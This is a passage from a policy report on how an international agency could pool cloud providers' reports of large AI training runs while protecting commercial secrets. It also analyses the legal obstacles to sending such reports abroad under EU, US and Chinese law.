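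Because of this difference, one classification period probably won't suit every field. An agency could downgrade dates and amounts a year after the run, when a leak would do little commercial harm, while still protecting owners and accounts. It could delete internet addresses earlier. Deleting everything after a year would be safer, but then the agency couldn't recheck old reports if an investigation revealed that a customer had been a front company.

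### What each protection would cost

The simplest protection is to delay the reports. The earlier run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, for example, was split into three consecutive parts of 39 days each. If providers report each part as it ends, the agency has two reports by day 78, with 39 days of training left. With a 90-day delay, it would receive the first report on day 129, 12 days after training ended, and the last on day 207. The agency could still establish who had trained what, but it couldn't warn anyone in time to stop the run.

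The agency could avoid much of this drawback by delaying only people's access to the reports. Its computers would match new reports immediately, perhaps in encrypted form, and unseal a customer's reports early only if that customer's total passed 10^26 FLOP. All other reports would stay sealed until they had lost most of their commercial value. The seal would have to be technical, because a rule against staff reading the reports would not stop a hacker or a dishonest employee.

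Rounding has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses ranges for Schedule 3 production. Suppose providers reported compute in broad bands, and a training run was split into three parts that each fell in the band from 3×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The parts would total between 9×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP, so the agency couldn't tell whether the run was above 10^26. If it assumed the highest possible figure for each job, it would also flag a customer with two unrelated jobs of 3.5×10^25 FLOP, which total only 7×10^25.

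Narrower bands would solve this. If the band ran from 4×10^25 to 5×10^25, the three parts would come to at least 1.2×10^26. In general, if the top of each band is k times the bottom, the agency knows the total to within a factor of k, however many parts the run has. Cloud providers' estimates are already uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, because they don't know how much of the time the chips do useful work. Bands with a factor of 1.5 would therefore make detection only slightly harder. But they would also hide little from a competitor, so rounding the amount seems a poor way to protect secrets in a pool that has to add up parts.

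Rounding the dates is a bigger problem when reports carry no usable names. In the earlier example of 200 such reports, about five groups of three jobs would start in the same week and have the same length by coincidence. If providers gave only the month in which a job started, about 91 groups would match by coincidence. An inspector could look into five groups but would struggle with 91. Exact dates are also among the fields that competitors most want, so it is better to keep them exact and seal them.

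Replacing customers' names with codes barely weakens detection if each customer has the same code in every country. Analysts would see that customer 4172 had jobs in countries A, B and C and could add them up without knowing who the customer was. The code should be a random number, not a hash, and a small office should hold the list matching codes to names.

The protection would be weakest for the best-known customers. If customer 4172 used several hundred thousand Amazon chips in Indiana, an analyst could guess without the list that it was Anthropic. Hiding the data centre as well would help, but it would make it harder for analysts to see that Microsoft and a smaller cloud company had reported the same chips. The agency could also replace each site with a code and let the office with the list answer questions about location.

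Somebody would still have to compare owners and payment accounts to link front companies. The agency could store these details apart from the dates and amounts, on a separate network with different staff, or leave them with the national authorities. A thief would then need to break into two systems to learn who was training what.

With separate storage, an analyst might notice that three customers had started training runs in the same week with the same model of chip, and ask the other office whether they had anything in common. This would take perhaps a few days, a tolerable delay in a four-month run. The greater loss would be the links that nobody thought to ask about, such as two firms with the same owner but different start dates. To find these, the office with the owners' details would have to search its own files regularly as well.

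The combination that would weaken detection least is therefore to keep exact figures under coded names, store the owners and accounts separately, and put a technical seal on files that have produced no match. This would protect an ordinary company from most employees acting alone and from a hacker who got into one system. It would do much less against a state that could recruit the people in both offices.

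### What a firm could do after a leak

Suppose a competitor obtains a developer's reports from the agency and releases its own model a month early to spoil the developer's launch. Under the rules of the chemical weapons agency (OPCW), the developer would have trouble even starting a case. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and the OPCW's Annex adds that the organisation is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality.

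The developer could ask its government to complain. The Director-General must investigate any allegation from a member state, but a company has no right to demand an investigation. If investigators identify an employee as the source, the Director-General can discipline that employee. A former employee may face a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again or the loss of financial benefits.

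In a serious case, the Director-General can also waive the employee's immunity so that a national court can hear it. The OPCW policy reserves this for cases in which investigators have established individual responsibility and the breach has caused damage. The employee can challenge the waiver. Member states should then take legal action, but the employee may now live in a state outside the convention, which the Director-General could only try to persuade. Establishing individual responsibility can also be hard, as in the Douma investigation, where the investigators never found out who had sent the document to the website.

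The convention created a Confidentiality Commission to handle disputes between a state and the organisation. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) lists people from China, Iran, Russia and Britain among those elected to serve until April 2027. The Commission can also consider disputes between two states, or any other confidentiality dispute that the member states' annual conference refers to it. It first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when both sides are states and have agreed to accept one.

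The Commission took some care to be independent. OPCW records show that it wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, to handle its paperwork, because the OPCW's own lawyers might appear to have a conflict of interest. But OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had called on the Commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997, and there is no public sign that it has decided a real one since then. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described its members preparing for another mock case and said they were ready "if called upon".

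The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has made no known decision in twenty-nine years. This could mean that the OPCW protects commercial secrets well, that governments prefer to settle disputes quietly, or that firms don't know when somebody has read their files. In any of these cases, a compute agency that copied the Commission would be adopting an untested procedure.

American chemical firms have a better remedy at home. The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention lets them sue the United States for certain losses that OPCW inspectors cause, so they don't have to overcome the organisation's immunity. A treaty on training-run reports could require every member to pass a similar law. It would have to specify which government pays if the developer is from country D, the chips are in country A and the leak occurs at the agency. The simplest choice is the government that sent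 the report, since it chose to share the information and can complain to the agency afterwards.

Another possibility is to let firms bring claims directly to independent arbitrators, with awards paid from a fund to which all members contribute. Employees of international organisations can already take claims to a tribunal. Whelan could do so over his treatment by the OPCW, but a chemical firm could not have done so over a leaked customer list. When the European Court of Human Rights decided in a 1999 case whether a national court could respect the European Space Agency's immunity, it considered whether the claimants had another reasonable way to bring their claims. Offering firms arbitration would therefore also make the agency's own immunity easier to defend in Europe.

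To prove its loss, the developer would still have to show that the competitor had used the report, that this had changed the release date, and how much revenue the lost month was worth. A fixed payment for each leaked report would avoid most of this argument. If the payment also fell as the report aged, the agency would have a financial reason to guard current reports most closely.

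## Whether the law allows the reports to leave the country

To reach a pool, a training-run report must pass from the cloud provider to its national authority, and then from that authority to an international agency or a foreign counterpart. Laws that bind the provider can block the first transfer, and laws that bind officials can block the second.

Suppose a small AI company rents chips for a run of 4×10^25 FLOP. The provider's report gives the company's name and registration number, its two owners and their dates of birth, an engineer as contact person, a payment account, login addresses, the amount of compute, the dates and the data centre. Whether the law allows this report to be sent abroad depends on whether the provider files it in Ireland, the United States or China.

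### Filed in Ireland: what counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data about living people, not companies, so it doesn't cover the company's name, registration number or compute use. It does cover the owners' and the engineer's details, and it may cover the login addresses if someone could use them to identify a person. If the customer is a sole trader, the GDPR would cover the whole report, including the chip-hours, because a sole trader and their business are legally the same person.

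Data protection law covers owners even when the information concerns their business. *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) discusses a judgment of 3 September 2026 in which the EU's Court of Justice had to weigh data protection against national rules that made companies' shareholders public. Both this case and the 2022 ruling on ownership registers concerned publication. A pool that only authorities could read would intrude less, but the names in it would still be personal data.

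Replacing the names with codes might help. In September 2025 the Court held that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying the people behind the codes. The agency would be unlikely to meet that condition if it kept the list of names itself, even in a separate office, so the list would have to stay with the national authorities. Even then, the data would remain personal for the Irish authority, and it isn't clear whether the transfer rules would still apply to what it sent.

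This area of law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of its "Digital Omnibus". White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition and add standards for coded data. Member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

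### Three routes out of the EU

If Irish law required the report, the provider could lawfully file it, because the GDPR allows personal data to be handled to meet a legal obligation. The authority would then need its own legal grounds for sharing the report and a permitted route for the transfer. The transfer rules cover international organisations regardless of location, so they would apply even to an agency with offices in Dublin.

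The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country or international organisation protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. The Commission adopted its first such decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, on 15 July 2025 (McGrath and Campinos 2025, *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos*). Personal data can now go there without further safeguards (Inside Privacy, *Adequacy decision for the European Patent Organisation*). The decision came seven years after the GDPR began to apply, even though the patent body is old and every EU country belongs to it, so a new agency with American and Chinese members could expect a long wait.

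Without an adequacy decision, the authority can rely on safeguards agreed between public bodies. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020) describe how governments can put these safeguards in a binding agreement, or authorities can put them in an administrative arrangement, which a data protection regulator must authorise. Either can have many parties. The Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says the text should include specific purposes, a limit on how long the recipient keeps the data, a right for people to see and correct their data, and independent supervision.

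Some of these conditions would affect how a pool worked:

- The agreement should normally forbid recipients to pass the data to anyone outside it, or to another ministry at home, without the sender's express permission. A binding promise from the other ministry to respect the same safeguards can sometimes replace permission.
- The Irish authority would have to tell the two owners individually that it was sending their details abroad. The agreement could allow exceptions, for instance to protect an investigation.
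- Computers could raise an alert, but as a general rule they should not make the final decision if it has legal effects on a person. An automatic order to cut off a sole trader's chips would probably break this rule.
- People should have access to a court and to compensation. If the agency has immunity, the agreement could provide for binding arbitration, and the Irish authority could promise to pay for any damage.

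The Irish authority must also assess whether the recipient's national law would prevent it from honouring these promises. However well the agreement is worded, a foreign regulator may sincerely agree to use a report only for AI safety and then receive a lawful order to give it to an intelligence service.

The European Commission would follow a separate but similar regulation if it shared personal data from AI developers' notifications. The EDPS (2024), the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, has published a model arrangement for sending personal data to international organisations, which drafters could use as a starting point.

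The last route is an exception for transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or national law. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) add that a foreign authority can't invoke the exception merely because both sides have laws against the same thing. It must also be clear from EU or national law that such transfers are permitted for that purpose. A treaty that promotes international cooperation towards the same goal can be evidence of this if the EU or its member states have joined it.

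The Board says that authorities may not use the exception for large-scale, systematic transfers, even though the GDPR doesn't expressly limit it to occasional ones. An Irish authority might therefore rely on the exception to answer one request about a suspected split run, but monthly exchange, or a register that receives every report, would need an adequacy decision or agreed safeguards. The transfer rules would hardly affect advance notices, which need not name anyone except perhaps the official on duty.

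Draft EU legislation may have put this limit in doubt. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that a campaigner has asked the Board to confirm that the limit will still apply to automatic exchanges of tax data, because the draft's wording could suggest otherwise. If the exception covered routine exchanges, automatic exchange of training-run reports would be much easier to justify.

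### Trade secrets and direct demands in Europe

The parts of the report that the GDPR doesn't cover can still be confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they obtain under the Act. It also allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

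That permission is useful, but it mentions regulators of other countries, not international organisations, so an agency would need a clearer legal basis. It also applies to information that authorities obtain under the AI Act, whereas cloud providers' reports would come from a new law. That law should contain a clause naming the agency and the purposes for which the authority may share reports.

The EU's Data Act would make it difficult for an agency to skip the national authority and ask the provider directly. The relevant part, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, requires cloud providers to take all adequate measures to prevent foreign or international governmental access to non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Providers that receive a demand from a foreign authority can ask Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur,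 for help. Its page *International governmental access to data* confirms that the rules concern only non-personal data.

The GDPR sets a similar barrier for personal data. According to the National Law Review, a foreign authority's demand is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Even then, the provider needs separate grounds for disclosing the data and a permitted way to transfer it. American law can conflict with these rules, because since 2018 the CLOUD Act has required US providers to comply with valid US legal demands for records they control, even those stored abroad. If Washington demanded the Irish records from Amazon, the company could face conflicting obligations under US and EU law. A request from one government to the other would avoid this conflict.

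### Filed in the United States

America's Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. The Act therefore doesn't stop a provider from voluntarily reporting a customer's chip-hours to a foreign government or an international agency, although the contract with the customer might.

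The US government can subpoena a provider for basic details such as a customer's name, address, session times and means of payment, but it generally needs a court order or warrant for other usage records. A provider can also disclose records with the customer's consent, which it could make a condition of large contracts. These procedures suit inquiries about particular customers. The safest legal basis for requiring every provider to report every large run would be a new act of Congress that clearly overrides the limits on disclosure. The Department of Commerce based its 2024 proposal on the president's emergency economic powers, but the proposal never took effect, so no court decided whether those powers were sufficient.

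The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. The Act covers trade secrets and confidential information about a firm's operations and spending. A training-run report contains a good deal of such information. An official at the Department of Commerce would therefore need legal authority to send one to a foreign counterpart, even if both thought sharing it would be useful.

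"Authority" here means a statute, or a regulation that rests on power Congress has granted, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Congress granted such power in its 1998 law on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects companies' confidential information from public requests but lets the government give it to the OPCW and other member states under the convention's secrecy rules. A law on training-run reports could copy these provisions almost word for word.

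The legal risk of sending a report abroad also depends on the confidentiality rules in force when the company submitted it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that the government might owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not for disclosing data submitted after the law had changed to allow it. Congress should therefore tell providers and developers from the start that their reports may go abroad. Reports submitted before then would be riskier to send to a new agency.

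The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data is probably the least important restriction, though it sounds the most threatening. Since April 2025, it has restricted transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. It binds companies and other private parties, even if the data is coded or encrypted. But the threshold is more than 100,000 people for ordinary identifiers and more than 10,000 for personal financial data. A pool of 200 reports with ten names in each would hold details of 2,000 people. The rule also exempts the US government's official business and transactions that federal law or certain international agreements require or authorise.

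### Filed in China

A Chinese authority could easily get the report from Alibaba or Tencent, but those companies could not freely send it abroad. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give any data stored there, however harmless, to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and, in serious cases, lose its licence.

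Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal data. Both articles require Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. They also cover the Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions in mainland China, because Chinese partner companies operate those regions and would hold the customer records.

The law doesn't settle whether an international agency would count as a foreign law-enforcement body. A foreign AI regulator very likely would, since the Chinese term for law enforcement normally includes administrative agencies. But the article refers to the bodies of foreign countries, and an agency that China had joined would not belong to a foreign country. This argument would be stronger if the agency only compared reports and had no power to punish anyone. If its American or European members could use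 the reports to enforce their own rules, however, Beijing could reasonably see the agency as a go-between. Given this uncertainty, a sensible company would ask for approval.

Even if that argument succeeded, the report would still be subject to other Chinese rules that apply to any recipient abroad. Companies need a government security assessment before exporting "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. Since March 2024 they have not had to treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is or publicly designated it, which makes ordinary trade easier. One official notice would be enough to put training-run reports in that category. The personal information law also binds government bodies, which must store the personal data they handle in mainland China and carry out a security assessment if they really need to send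 any of it abroad.

China's state-secrets law is the most serious obstacle. It covers defence as well as economic, scientific and technological matters whose disclosure could harm national security. A revised version that took effect in May 2024 added rules on "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked from a government office. Illegally supplying state secrets to any organisation outside mainland China is a crime that can carry life imprisonment, so the ban would apply whether or not the agency was a law-enforcement body. A provider might not know in advance whether officials would consider the size of a leading developer's training run a secret.

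The Chinese government can approve all of these transfers. In practice, then, an agency would receive Chinese reports only from the Chinese government, and only those the government chose to release.

### What a treaty can cure, and the dispute over tax data

A treaty could help in all three places. It could contain the safeguards the GDPR requires, commit Congress to passing a law authorising disclosure, and give Chinese authorities a basis for approving transfers. But a treaty that merely orders governments to exchange data may not be enough, as Belgium has found with its reports to the American tax authorities.

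The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) is the American law that inspired the worldwide exchange of bank data. Under an agreement that Belgium signed in April 2014, Belgian banks report accounts held by American citizens to the Belgian finance ministry, which sends the data to the United States every year. The reports include names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers, balances and income. Some of the customers are "accidental Americans", who were born in the United States but have no other real tie to it. In December 2020, one of them and an association representing accidental Americans complained to the Belgian data protection authority.

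The Belgian data protection authority banned the transfers in May 2023. A Brussels court annulled its decision that December because the reasons were inadequate. In April 2025 the authority again found the transfers unlawful, but gave the ministry a year to make them comply. According to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*, the authority accepted that an agreement like the FATCA one could in principle provide a legal basis. The FATCA agreement didn't, because it contained no data protection safeguards, no limit on how long the United States could keep the data and no enforceable rights for the account holders. It also covered every American customer, whether or not there was any sign of tax evasion. The authority rejected the public-interest exception as well, because the transfers were large, regular and systematic.

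Belgium appealed again, and in November 2025 the Brussels court referred 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025). The Court of Justice will probably answer in 2027 or 2028, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Sharing tax records with US* describes a tool that accidental Americans can use in the meantime to request deletion of their data held in Belgium.

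Courts and regulators elsewhere have been more willing to accept FATCA transfers. The French Council of State and a Luxembourg court both upheld them under Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps agreements from before 24 May 2016 in force if they complied with the EU law of the time. The Brussels court was not persuaded by the French decisions, partly because the Court of Justice had since tightened its requirements for the collection of tax data. This disagreement hardly matters for training-run reports, because a treaty on them would be new and could not rely on Article 96. It would have to satisfy the GDPR in full from the start.

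Several of the 13 questions apply almost directly to a pool. In *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Brussels court asked whether the safeguards must be in the agreement itself or can be in the national law that implements it. Until the Court answers, putting them in the treaty would be prudent. The Brussels court also asked whether it matters that the United States doesn't send equivalent data back. If that matters, an arrangement in which Europe supplied full reports and the United States supplied only index entries would be harder to defend.

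The EU's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States was designed mainly for commercial data and may not cover transfers for tax purposes. If it doesn't, Ireland probably couldn't use it to send training-run reports to an American regulator either.

The bank data were also legally vulnerable because the agreement selected people by nationality rather than by any sign of risk. A pool would select customers by how much compute they used, and would hold far fewer names. That seems easier to justify at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24, where nearly all the customers would be harmless. But the lower threshold makes it possible to find split runs, so evidence that the method needs that threshold would also be part of the legal case.

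Even a carefully written treaty has limits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada because parts of it violated fundamental rights. In the United States, a treaty can't override the Constitution, and the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that if a treaty doesn't take effect in domestic law by itself, courts can't enforce it until Congress passes a law to implement it. In China, a treaty could oblige the government to consider a request, but officials would still decide what was a state secret. Every government would also keep some form of national security exemption.

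A treaty can also become outdated. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary of the Belgian decision, the authority criticized Belgium for showing no willingness to seek changes to the agreement in the nine years since the GDPR entered into force. A compute treaty should therefore include a date for reviewing its safeguards and allow members to suspend transfers of personal data without stopping other transfers.

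That last provision would be easier to apply if authorities kept the owners' details in their own country for encrypted matching and routinely sent only the rest of each report. Requesting particular people's details after a match is also easier to justify legally than sending everyone's in advance, though the treaty would have to cover the matching too.

| Field | Legal obstacle | Possible basis for transfer |
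|---|---|---|
| Company's name, registration number and entity identifier | Usually outside the GDPR, except for sole traders; US and EU confidentiality rules if the customer relationship is secret; Chinese approval | Confidentiality arrangement that names the agency; act of Congress; approval by Beijing |
| Owners' and directors' names and dates of birth | GDPR; Chinese personal information law | Treaty with data protection safeguards; public-interest exception for an occasional request; Chinese security assessment |
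| Contact person and login addresses | GDPR, if they identify a person; limits on what US providers may volunteer to the US government | Leave them out of the pool, or release them on request after a match |
| Payment accounts | GDPR for a person's account; US Trade Secrets Act for a company's | Encrypted matching under a treaty, with an act of Congress that authorises it |
| Amount of compute and dates | Trade-secret rules in the EU and US; possibly state secrets in China | Reporting law that announces the sharing in advance; approval by Beijing |
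| Data centre and chip model | Trade-secret rules; state secrets if the site also does government work | Coded location under the treaty, with the real one available on request |
| Anything about a military or intelligence customer | Secrecy laws and the national security exemption | None without the government's consent |
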